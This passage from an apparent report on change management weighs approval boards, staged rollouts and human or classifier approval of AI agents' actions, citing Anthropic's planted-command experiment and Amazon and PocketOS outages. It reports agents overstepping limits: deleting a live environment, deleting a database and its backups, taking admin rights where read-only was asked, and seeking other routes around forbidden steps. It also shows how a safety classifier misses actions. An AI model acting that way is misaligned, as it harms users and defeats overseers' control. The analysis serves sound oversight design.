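4. **Judge the damage.** A model trained on past cases considers how many machines and customers the fault affects.
5. **Stop.** If the damage is serious enough, Gandalf halts the rollout and alerts the team, which investigates and repairs or reverses the update.

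For the timing in step 3, let *B* be the number of times a fault appeared in the 72 hours before an update, and *P*ᵢ the number of times it appeared afterwards within time window *i*. The windows are one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and the whole period since the update, with weights *w*ᵢ of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The update's score is the sum, over the windows in which *P*ᵢ is greater than *B*, of:

*w*ᵢ × log((*P*ᵢ − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1))

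Suppose a fault appears 40 times in the hour after an update. If it appeared only once beforehand, that window adds 8 × log 20, which is strong evidence that the update caused the fault. If it appeared 39 times beforehand, the window adds 8 × log(1/20), a negative number, because the machines were already failing. Gandalf then checks whether the fault is concentrated where the update was deployed.

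A fast version of this analysis uses data from the hour before and after each update and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower version uses 30 days of data and takes about three hours.

Gandalf stops a bad rollout automatically but leaves the reversal to people. A company can automate the reversal too, by having the same signal trigger a reinstall of the previous version. Like a manual back-out, an automatic one won't restore data that the new version has already converted or deleted.

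#### What Gandalf caught and missed

The 155 critical failures Gandalf caught were in updates to the software on the machines that run customers' programs. About 92% of its alerts on these updates were correct. The paper also claims that Gandalf caught every bad update, but this means only that none caused a high-impact outage, so smaller faults may have slipped through.

Gandalf assessed over 1,200 regional rollouts of the services that manage those machines. It raised 39 alerts, two of them false, and missed two real problems. Recall normally means the share of bad rollouts caught, which here is 37 out of 39, or about 95%. The paper reports a recall of 99.8%, which seems to be the share of approved rollouts that were sound. Even 95% is far better than any recorded result for an approval board.

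In one case, Gandalf correctly stopped an update at the canary stage, but the team behind the update said the failures were unrelated to it, and the release manager overrode the stop. Gandalf stopped the update again at the pilot stage. This time the team investigated properly and found that its update had caused the failures. A company that lets staff override such a stop should probably require them to investigate first.

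Delayed faults are harder to catch. One network update began crashing machines a day after it arrived because its script did not handle one hardware version. Gandalf traced the crashes to the update in time only because the rollout was still in its early stages. If the update had reached every region within a day, the same detection would have come too late.

Another update deleted an important folder, but this caused no measurable fault until a customer's update later tried to use the folder and failed. Gandalf attributed the failure to the customer's update.

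Rare faults can also get through the first stages. Suppose an update crashes one server in 500. If the first stage has 100 servers, there is an 82% chance that none crashes. With 1,000 servers the chance falls to about 14%, but a fault that crashes every server would then take down 1,000 instead of 100. Releasing the update in several stages of increasing size can address both problems.

### A description, the change or its effects

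These controls catch different failures because they observe different things.

| Control | What it observes | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval board | A written description, often days ahead | Anything the author left out |
| Peer review | The change itself | Effects on systems or data the reviewer doesn't know about |
| Risk score | The change and the history of earlier ones | New kinds of failure, and types of change it wasn't trained on |
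| Staged rollout | Effects on part of the live system | Rare, delayed or unmeasured harm, and harm that is already complete |
| Monitoring for unauthorised changes | Differences between the live system and its approved state | Bad changes that somebody approved |

A reviewer might have noticed the line in the update that deleted the folder, but Gandalf had nothing to detect at the time. Few reviewers of the network update would know every version of the hardware, but the crashes were obvious once they began. A company that uses review and monitoring together has a reasonable chance of catching both faults.

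A reviewer and a two-day rollout could both miss a problem with connection pooling. The reviewer may not know about payroll's special connection, and if payroll runs once a month, the rollout may finish before anything fails. The company could first run the payroll job against a test copy of the database to see the failure without waiting for payday.

Some harm is done within seconds. Suppose a shop issues 60,000 refunds an hour and a change sends them to the wrong accounts. Even if the first stage handles only 1% of refunds and the software stops the change after five minutes, 50 refunds will have gone to the wrong people. Reversing the change prevents further errors but doesn't recover those payments. An action that happens only once, such as deleting a backup, has no small first stage, so the company has to catch the mistake beforehand.

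None of these controls compares two teams' plans either. Two changes that clash, like the network and database teams' plans for the same Saturday night, could each pass review and get a low risk score. A staged rollout might reveal the clash, but only after customers had started to lose service. A company that closes its approval board should therefore keep the shared calendar and make somebody responsible for checking it.

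## Do people catch errors when AI produces the changes?

People often miss errors in changes produced by AI. In an experiment with 1,053 testers, only about one in seven rejected a dangerous command from a coding agent. As AI writes more of companies' code, colleagues review it less closely. The evidence is mixed on whether more changes fail as a result. One detailed study found no rise in the share of changes that undo an earlier one, while DORA's surveys link AI use to less stable releases.

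### How users answer an agent's requests

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%.

Most requests are probably safe, so an approval rate that high doesn't prove that users are careless. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. A rejected plan isn't always a caught error, since some users will prefer another approach, but users who reject that many plans are evidently reading them.

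This is mildly encouraging for change management, because a change request is more like a plan than a single command. But the user who rejects Claude's plan usually asked for the work and knows what it should achieve, whereas a member of a change advisory board often doesn't know the goal.

The 97% also covers only the requests that users still see. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request. Many of these rules allow any program in Python or another language to run, so in practice they allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests altogether.

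### An experiment with planted commands

To measure a catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers used the agent in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, without ever running the command.

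Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier is itself a language model with instructions about what to block. Anthropic's totals give this breakdown:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
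| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little. They rejected about 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to spot.

The testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's catch rate didn't fall as sessions went on.

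An engineer working on her own company's database would have more reason to be careful than these testers, who had nothing of their own to lose. Whether people expect a threat also matters. In scalex.dev's browser game, players who knew they were looking for threats missed only a third of them. Approvers at work are more like Anthropic's testers in this respect, because they mostly see harmless requests and aren't told that a threat is coming.

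Anthropic had an interest in this result because it sells Claude Code and benefits if customers can leave the product running for hours. It doesn't report how many safe commands the testers rejected. Its earlier article does report false alarms for the classifier, which were 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using.

#### Where the classifier fails

The earlier article also reports a test of the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed code, and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. These cases can't be used to compare how well people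 and software catch such actions, because Anthropic collected some of them from sessions in which an employee had rejected the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. The classifier did worse on the real cases when Anthropic included both the explanations and the results of earlier commands. Human approvers normally see the explanation, and in the warehouse example a well-written plan misled both the engineer and her manager.

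An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. A classifier caught the mismatch, but a person who didn't know what that role allows could easily have missed it.

#### Real sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review. It looked for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

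That difference is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, and they may have used manual approval for riskier work. Also, if the safety software flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, auto mode would have a lower percentage even if it were no safer.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its plans in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to live systems. People may catch more errors in that setting than in a test where they caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, because an engineer who expects a risky change probably reads it much more carefully than a tester answering a fiftieth routine request. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

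### Review when AI writes most of the code

A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer asks colleagues to accept into a shared program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, that number had roughly doubled, and AI was writing about 90% of the company's pull requests.

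| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. If the percentages in the table start from the same period as those totals, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

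After the increase, the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Approving without comment isn't necessarily careless, since the code may have been fine, but the pattern suggests that each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of time for close reading and approved the extra pull requests quickly.

#### Why reversals stayed flat

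Even so, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. The human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching many serious faults, or automated review, which expanded over the same months, may have caught those faults instead. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Reversals are also a narrow measure of failure, because a team may repair a fault by writing new code instead of removing the old. He and colleagues point out that their measures don't capture defects and incidents. They estimate that AI use raised bug fixes per developer 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Developers followed AI-written pull requests with bug fixes about as often as with new features, which is somewhat reassuring. The study therefore gives evidence against a sudden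 drop in quality, but it could have missed a slower decline.

He et al. compared pull requests by the same developer in the same month and found that those written by AI were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from the first review to acceptance.

#### Other companies and open-source projects

People also review public code less often when it shows signs of AI use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed signs of it. Some developers leave no trace of using AI, so the true gap could be wider.

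By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for pull requests made with AI and 46% for the rest. Longer pull requests probably explain part of the drop. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so comments per line would have fallen to about 57% of the earlier level even if reviewers had written just as many on each pull request.

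Projects don't always focus their remaining reviews on the changes that most need them. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without any explicit review. About two-thirds came from contributors who didn't own any of the code they were changing. Projects approved AI-assisted work from people who owned little of the code faster and with less scrutiny than work from core members. A cautious project would do the reverse, since Meta's records suggest that an author's experience with the code helps predict which changes cause outages.

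### DORA's surveys of AI use

DORA's surveys link AI adoption to less stable software delivery. In its 2024 survey of about 3,000 people, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 1.5% fall in the speed and volume of delivery and a 7.2% fall in its stability, according to TechTarget. In 2025, with about 5,000 respondents, AI adoption was linked to faster delivery, but DORA's report still described it as "currently associated with increasing instability" (quoted in RedMonk, 2025).

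According to Google Cloud, DORA's explanation is that AI speeds up the writing of software and so exposes weaknesses in later steps. A team that produces more changes without strong automated tests and quick feedback will release more faults. This fits the results, but as with DORA's work on approval boards, cause and effect could run the other way, because teams with unstable systems may be under the most pressure to adopt AI.

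DORA's finding and the flat rate of reversals could both be true, because a team that rushes out a repair has had a failure by DORA's definition but hasn't reversed a change. The company in He and colleagues' study also had unusually favourable conditions, including many new projects and no spending limit on AI tools. If DORA's explanation is right, a company whose AI-written changes keep failing should improve its tests before it adds approvers.

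### How much work is it to approve everything?

Suppose a company runs 200 agents, and each sends 15 actions a day for approval. If a reviewer needs three minutes per action, reviewing them all takes 150 hours a day. The company could instead require approval for only a tenth of the actions.

| | Approve every action | Approve a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 3,000 | 300 |
| Review time | 150 hours | 15 hours |
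| Reviewers needed, at six hours each | 25 | 3 |

If the company assigns only five reviewers to all 3,000 requests, each reviewer has 36 seconds per request. They may well keep up, but only by approving requests they haven't checked, which is the rubber-stamping that AWS warns about.

Reviewing only a tenth of the actions helps if that tenth includes enough of the harmful ones. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 actions would do harm, and hurried reviewers who see everything catch 15% of those, or between four and five a day. A random tenth would contain only about three harmful actions, so even perfect reviewers would catch fewer. But at Meta, the riskiest 10% of code changes included the causes of 42% of outages. If the company's rules picked out harmful agent actions equally well, reviewers would see about 13 of them and would need to catch just over a third to beat reviewing everything.

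They would have a reasonable chance of that, because about one request in 24 would be harmful instead of one in 100, and they would have the full three minutes for each. But with a risk score as weak as ING's, the company would do little better than choosing requests at random.

The company should also limit how many requests each person handles in a row. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 requests, which a reviewer spending three minutes on each would reach in two and a half hours. If ten people shared the 300 requests, each would handle 30 in an hour and a half. The testers were answering requests while doing other work, so people who only review might not get worse in the same way, but shorter shifts have little downside.

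The other 2,700 actions would run without anyone's approval, so the company has to rely on restrictions, such as the limits on server restarts, to keep a wrong action from doing much damage.

### Amazon's outages

People disagreed about how much AI contributed to two widely reported outages at Amazon. Most of the detail about Amazon's response comes from internal documents that journalists saw, and the company disputes parts of the coverage.

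#### December 2025

The Financial Times based its report of the first case on four unnamed sources, and GeekWire summarised it. AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a system, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention.

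Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the outage. According to Tessl, which sells tools for AI coding, Amazon also said that the engineer had broader access than expected and that its coding agents typically ask for authorisation before they act.

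The two accounts are compatible, because the agent may have chosen to delete the environment and the role may have given it permissions it shouldn't have had. The newspaper also reported a second AI-related outage, which Amazon says took place outside AWS.

Amazon then added several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access". The company doesn't say whether a colleague has to review each change to a live system or only the decision to give someone access. Reviewing access might have caught the misconfigured role, and reviewing each change might have caught the deletion.

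#### March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before a meeting about those incidents. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote to staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shop.

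Press reports, including one by Fortune (2026), described a new rule that senior engineers must sign off on AI-assisted changes. Others described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that engineers working on those systems had to document their changes and get two reviews before deploying them.

Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It also said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

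This denial doesn't rule out the 90-day programme. A rule that every change to a critical system needs two reviewers also applies to work done by hand, so it isn't a new requirement specific to AI users. The report of senior sign-off is harder to reconcile with Amazon's statement, and The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports that Amazon called that report inaccurate.

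#### Which control would have helped?

In December, narrower permissions would have been the most reliable protection. If the role hadn't allowed anyone to delete the environment, the agent's decision to delete it would have done no harm, whether or not someone was watching. An automatic rule against deleting live environments would have worked in much the same way.

A reviewer would also have had a fair chance of stopping this, since a plan to delete a whole environment is easy to notice, but only if they saw that step and knew the environment was live. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so a company shouldn't rely on a reviewer alone to stop such a deletion. A staged rollout wouldn't have helped with a one-off deletion.

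The wiki case is different because the AI tool only gave advice, which an engineer acted on. An approval gate on the tool's actions would not have applied. The engineer was in effect the human check on that advice, and accepted it.

A second reviewer would have helped only if they knew the advice was out of date, because checking it against the same wiki would have shown that it matched. Restricting the agent's permissions would have made no difference, and the engineer may have needed their access for ordinary work. Limiting how much of the shop one change could affect looks more promising, since Amazon says the mistake spread too far. Automated validation might have caught the problem if it had tried the change on a copy of the system or on a small part of the live one, but Amazon hasn't published enough detail to say whether such a test was possible.

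People outside Amazon also cannot match controls to the other three incidents, because the company has said only that they were separate and unrelated to AI.

#### After the 90 days

A 90-day programme that began in March would have ended in June, but Amazon doesn't appear to have published any results. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, October 2026) contains a memo to Amazon's software engineers about how to measure their work. According to the memo, counts of code changes and reviews have so far correlated well with useful results, but they are "deeply flawed" metrics because they are disconnected from what matters. By that standard, a report that engineers had completed every required review during the 90 days would be weak evidence that the reviews prevented outages.

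A fall in outages would also be hard to interpret. Amazon started the programme after an unusually bad week, so the following months would probably have been better even without it. A fairer test would compare the 335 systems with similar ones that kept the old rules, and count the faults that the second reviewer found after the first had missed them.

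## Do findings about software releases apply to agents' actions?

The findings apply only in part. Most of the reasons outside approvers miss faults in software releases also apply to agents' actions, and one probably applies more strongly. But DORA's advice to rely less on outside approval and more on tests and quick repair assumes that a company can repair the damage. It usually can after a bad release, but often can't after an agent makes a payment, sends a message or deletes data that has no backup. For those actions, even a reviewer who misses most errors may be worth paying for.

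### Which explanations carry over?

#### Distance from the work

DORA thinks boards miss faults partly because their members are too far from the work. For software, the remedy is a colleague who knows the code and can ask its author about it, but there may be no such colleague for an agent. The person who set the task knows its goal but may not know why the agent chose a particular step. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post for PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, Abdelwahab points out that people who run a command know why they are running it. An agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that interpretation can drift.

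Rerunning the task may not explain the step either. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with other agencies, warns that agents' decisions can be opaque and that identical prompts can lead to different actions.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the reason to refuse an action sometimes lies outside the action. Suppose an agent asks to give a contractor access to a shared folder. The contractor is genuine and the request looks ordinary, but an hour earlier the agent moved the staff's salary records into that folder. AWS recommends that a review request include the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the agent's past actions. In this example, the past actions matter most, and software can take them from a log without relying on the agent's account.

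#### Larger batches

Developers who have to wait for a board's approval are tempted to put more changes into each release. An agent has less reason to do this, because waiting does not burden it and it can fill in 40 request forms as easily as one.

The people answering the requests do have a reason to combine them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated how reversible various agent tools are, and one of the two researchers then reviewed a sample of 148 ratings. The reviewer approved 139 of these in batches after an AI system had proposed them. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong, because it rated a browser tool as having no effect and overlooked an option that writes a file.

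Approving all of an agent's actions in advance is the largest possible batch. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that automatic approval played a part in 80. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Ten approvals may therefore be a poor reason for a product to offer to "always allow" an action.

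Approving actions together is less dangerous than releasing changes together, because the software can still carry out the approved actions one at a time. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a bundle of 30 has a 26% chance of containing at least one bad refund. But the company can pay the first refund, check that it reached the right customer, and stop if it didn't.

An agent can also resubmit a rejected action with little effort, or look for another way to do the same thing. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A reviewer who stops an agent from deleting a database could then also rule out emptying its tables.

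#### Treating every change alike

DORA also criticises processes that give every change the same review, because reviewers then have too little time for the dangerous ones. This is easier to fix with agents, because software can sort each tool call by its inputs before anyone sees it, whereas a board has to trust the risk rating on a form. AWS also suggests automatically filtering out requests that break company policy, so that reviewers see only the doubtful ones.

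#### Vague descriptions

A board reads a summary of a change, but a gate can show an agent's exact tool call and then run exactly that call. This is an improvement, though an exact request can still be hard to understand. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, uninformative requests, which showed commands rather than their effects on files, contributed to 31 of the 290 incidents. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run.

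The improvement is greatest for actions with a few meaningful inputs. "Pay €480 to this account" is exact and easy to check. A 200-character database command is just as exact, but most approvers would need someone to tell them which rows it deletes.

### Why reversibility matters more

When a software release goes wrong, the team can usually reinstall the previous version, so the DevOps researchers could recommend replacing some pre-release checks with quick repair. That advice also suits an agent that writes code, since its changes go through the same tests and releases as everyone else's, but it is much less suitable for an agent that pays suppliers.

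According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the PocketOS agent deleted the database and its backups with a single call, so nobody could have noticed and stopped it in time. Abdelwahab says Railway has since recovered all the data. The deletion made the backups look unavailable to the customer, but Railway also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters.

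Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway (2026) announced in May that deletions through that interface could also be undone for 48 hours. Railway's redesign of the service made the same action reversible.

*CoAgent* (2026) describes a way to build undo into an agent's tools. Before a tool changes anything, it saves the information that a separate script would need to restore the old state. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool copies the database's structure and contents, because the deletion destroys them. *CoAgent* says that no script can undo sending external mail or making a payment.

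Few agent systems have anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep a memory between tasks, found that the ability to reverse earlier decisions and their effects was the rarest of the capabilities examined. Even fewer systems could reverse effects outside the system, such as payments.

#### Five degrees of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes:

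| Class | Can the company undo the action? | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: No effect | There is nothing to undo | Reading a database | Act alone |
| R1: Restorable | Yes, exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell someone |
| R2: Compensable | Nearly, at a limited and known cost | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3: Hard to recover | Only with a person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who can use a system | Ask every time |
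| R4: Irreversible | No | Sending a message to a customer | Never act alone |

Even a restorable action becomes harder to undo as time passes. In one test, an agent edited a file and then a person edited it. When the software restored the saved copy, it erased the person's work every time. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit, but it had to leave the decision to a person when both edits were on the same line.

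Of the 536 tools in their catalogue, 203 can change something, and the catalogue labels 115 of those (57%) irreversible. The labels are drafts, and the reviewer agreed exactly with only about half of those in the sample. In most of the disagreements, the reviewer thought the action was harder to undo than the label suggested.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports a far lower figure, with only 0.8% of about a million sampled tool calls by its customers' agents appearing irreversible. The two figures are compatible because the catalogue counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and most calls are probably reads and small edits. Anthropic's figure has its own weakness, because its model Claude judged each call without seeing the customer's whole system.

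If 0.8% is roughly right, a company could have a person review every irreversible action, which would be only one call in 125. That share may well rise, because nearly half of the calls in the sample were for software engineering, and an agent in customer service or finance would presumably send more messages and make more payments.

### When is a review worth its cost?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula under which an agent should ask a person if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, weigh the cost of review against the expected harm. But the guide's formula leaves out how often reviewers catch errors, and in Darapaneni and colleagues' model reviewers catch every one.

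A simple rule can include the catch rate. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *c* the catch rate and *L* the loss that the company avoids by catching it. A review pays when:

*p* × *c* × *L* > cost of the review

The table shows how much one review helps at three catch rates, assuming 1% of an agent's actions are harmful. The middle rate is the share of planted commands that Anthropic's testers caught.

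| Loss avoided | Catch rate of 30% | Catch rate of 13.6% | Catch rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $150 | $68 | $5 |
| $200 | $0.60 | $0.27 | $0.02 |

If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends three minutes on each request, a review costs $3. If 1% of requests would cause a loss and the reviewer catches 30% of those, reviews save money when the average loss is above $1,000. If the reviewer catches only 1% of them, the average loss has to be above $30,000, and if the reviewer catches none, reviews never save money. In that last case, the company may still want somebody to approve the action for legal reasons, but it shouldn't expect to have fewer accidents.

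The loss in the formula is the loss that remains after any undo. If deleting a database would cost $50,000 but a 48-hour undo reduces that to $500 of disruption, a review at the 30% catch rate is worth $1.50. The company could then let the agent act without review and save the reviewer's time for payments.

#### What delay costs

The cost of a review includes the cost of waiting for it. Waiting two hours to pay a supplier's invoice costs nothing if the invoice isn't due until Friday. But suppose a fault is stopping a shop's customers from paying, the shop is losing $40 a minute, and an agent proposes a repair. If a reviewer takes ten minutes to answer, the wait costs $400. If 1% of such repairs are wrong and a wrong one costs $50,000, a review that prevents 30% of those mistakes saves $150 on average, which is less than the wait costs.

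AWS recommends a time limit on approval requests, so that an agent doesn't wait forever for a reviewer who is away. After that limit, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default. The safe default for an invoice is not to pay it. But the shop loses another $40 every minute that nothing is done, so the company should decide in advance which repairs the agent may make without approval.

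Reviewers also reject some good actions. If they reject 2% of good actions, each worth $50 to the company, that adds about $1 to the cost of each review.

#### Why extra reviews can do harm

The formula treats each review separately, but frequent or hurried requests can make all of a person's reviews worse, as *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) notes.

Suppose a reviewer checks 20 payments a day, each of which could lose her company $50,000, and catches 30% of the harmful ones. The company then sends her another 300 requests a day, each of which could lose it $200, and her catch rate falls to 20% for everything. If 1% of all actions are harmful, the extra reviews prevent an average of $120 of losses a day, but her lower catch rate on the large payments adds an average of $1,000. The company is worse off even before counting what it pays her for the extra reviews.

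### The case for keeping human gates

The best argument for a gate is that a few errors could be extremely expensive, and a company can't learn how likely they are from a short run of successes. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 transfers without a harmful one. If 0.3% of its transfers were harmful, it would still have a run that good about 5% of the time. If a bad transfer could lose $5 million, then at that 0.3% rate a reviewer who catches 30% of harmful transfers is worth $4,500 per transfer. The formula also counts a $5 million loss as only a thousand times worse than a $5,000 one, which understates the harm to a small firm that would have to close.

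ASD recommends human approval where an error would have serious consequences, such as before a system reset or the deletion of critical records. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when the agent needs approval. ASD (2026) again argued for human approval in August, after an agent behaved unexpectedly, and advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information.

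Unfamiliar behaviour is a reason to have a person review an agent's actions rather than rely on a fixed rule, because a rule blocks only what its author thought of. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the agencies' advice to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" until security practices and standards mature. A payments clerk might notice that an agent is paying a supplier the company stopped using last year, even if no rule covers old suppliers. It is uncertain how often reviewers notice such things, but they probably do so more often when they know the business and see few requests.

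Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* draws a similar lesson from Amazon's outages in March 2026. It recommends senior review of AI-assisted changes that affect revenue, compliance or customer experience. It bases this partly on the claim that language models predict text without understanding consequences. The recommendation holds without that claim, because an agent that is right 99.9% of the time can still make a ruinous payment.

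Responsibility is another argument for gates, but a weaker one. A gate records a named person's decision, and segregation of duties may require a second person. But a company can also make somebody responsible for an agent without asking them to approve each action. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Amazon does this by giving each agent its own identity and logging which employee it acted for. If an agent causes an outage, Amazon holds the person who deployed it responsible.

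### The case against relying on them

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, told The Register that people who approve agents' actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", as The Next Web reports. He compares them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), people also tend to trust automation even when it is wrong, and some reviewers have no real power to fix what they find. ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* calls reviewers of fast-moving agents a rubber stamp that creates a "false sense of security".

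A company that overestimates its reviewers can lose much more money if that confidence leads it to drop other protections, such as payment limits. Suppose it makes payments of up to $50,000 and 1% of them are harmful. Without any protection, it would lose an average of up to $500 per payment. If it believes its reviewers catch 90% of bad payments, it expects to lose up to $50 per payment, but if they catch only 13.6%, it loses up to $432. A $5,000 limit on each payment would have kept the average loss to $50 or less, even without reviewers.

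IBM's objection is about fairness. According to The Next Web, IBM warns that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", and wants people to be accountable at every stage of an AI system's development instead. A company could easily blame an approver who had 30 seconds and no way to see what a command would do.

Human approval steps can also distract a company from setting technical limits. The token that the PocketOS agent found gave access to everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab admits that its process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment should have kept the agent away from the live database.

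Technical limits have weaknesses too. Amazon combines fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum level of access for each agent and narrower permissions for each task, but The Next Web's article says none of this is foolproof. Brandwine describes agents that fixate on one destructive step, such as deleting a database to upgrade it. If they are told only that they lack permission, they look for another way to do it. He says explaining why the step is forbidden works much better. The ban still has to remain, because an explanation is only an instruction.

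Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action. It found that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions' experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they were watching the work and stepping in when necessary. Some of the difference may come from which users keep using the product, or from experienced users attempting harder tasks.

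A person can step in while an agent spends an hour writing a program, but not during a payment that takes a second. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. Its evidence is a good reason not to require approval for every edit to a program, but it is little help in deciding whether a person should approve a transfer.

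The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. ASD wants layers of technical limits as well as human approval, and tells companies not to rely on any one control. Abdelwahab argues for technical limits, yet Railway's own agent holds destructive operations until a user has reviewed them. The 48-hour undo would have saved PocketOS's database, but that review would not have, because a different company's agent deleted the database through the API.
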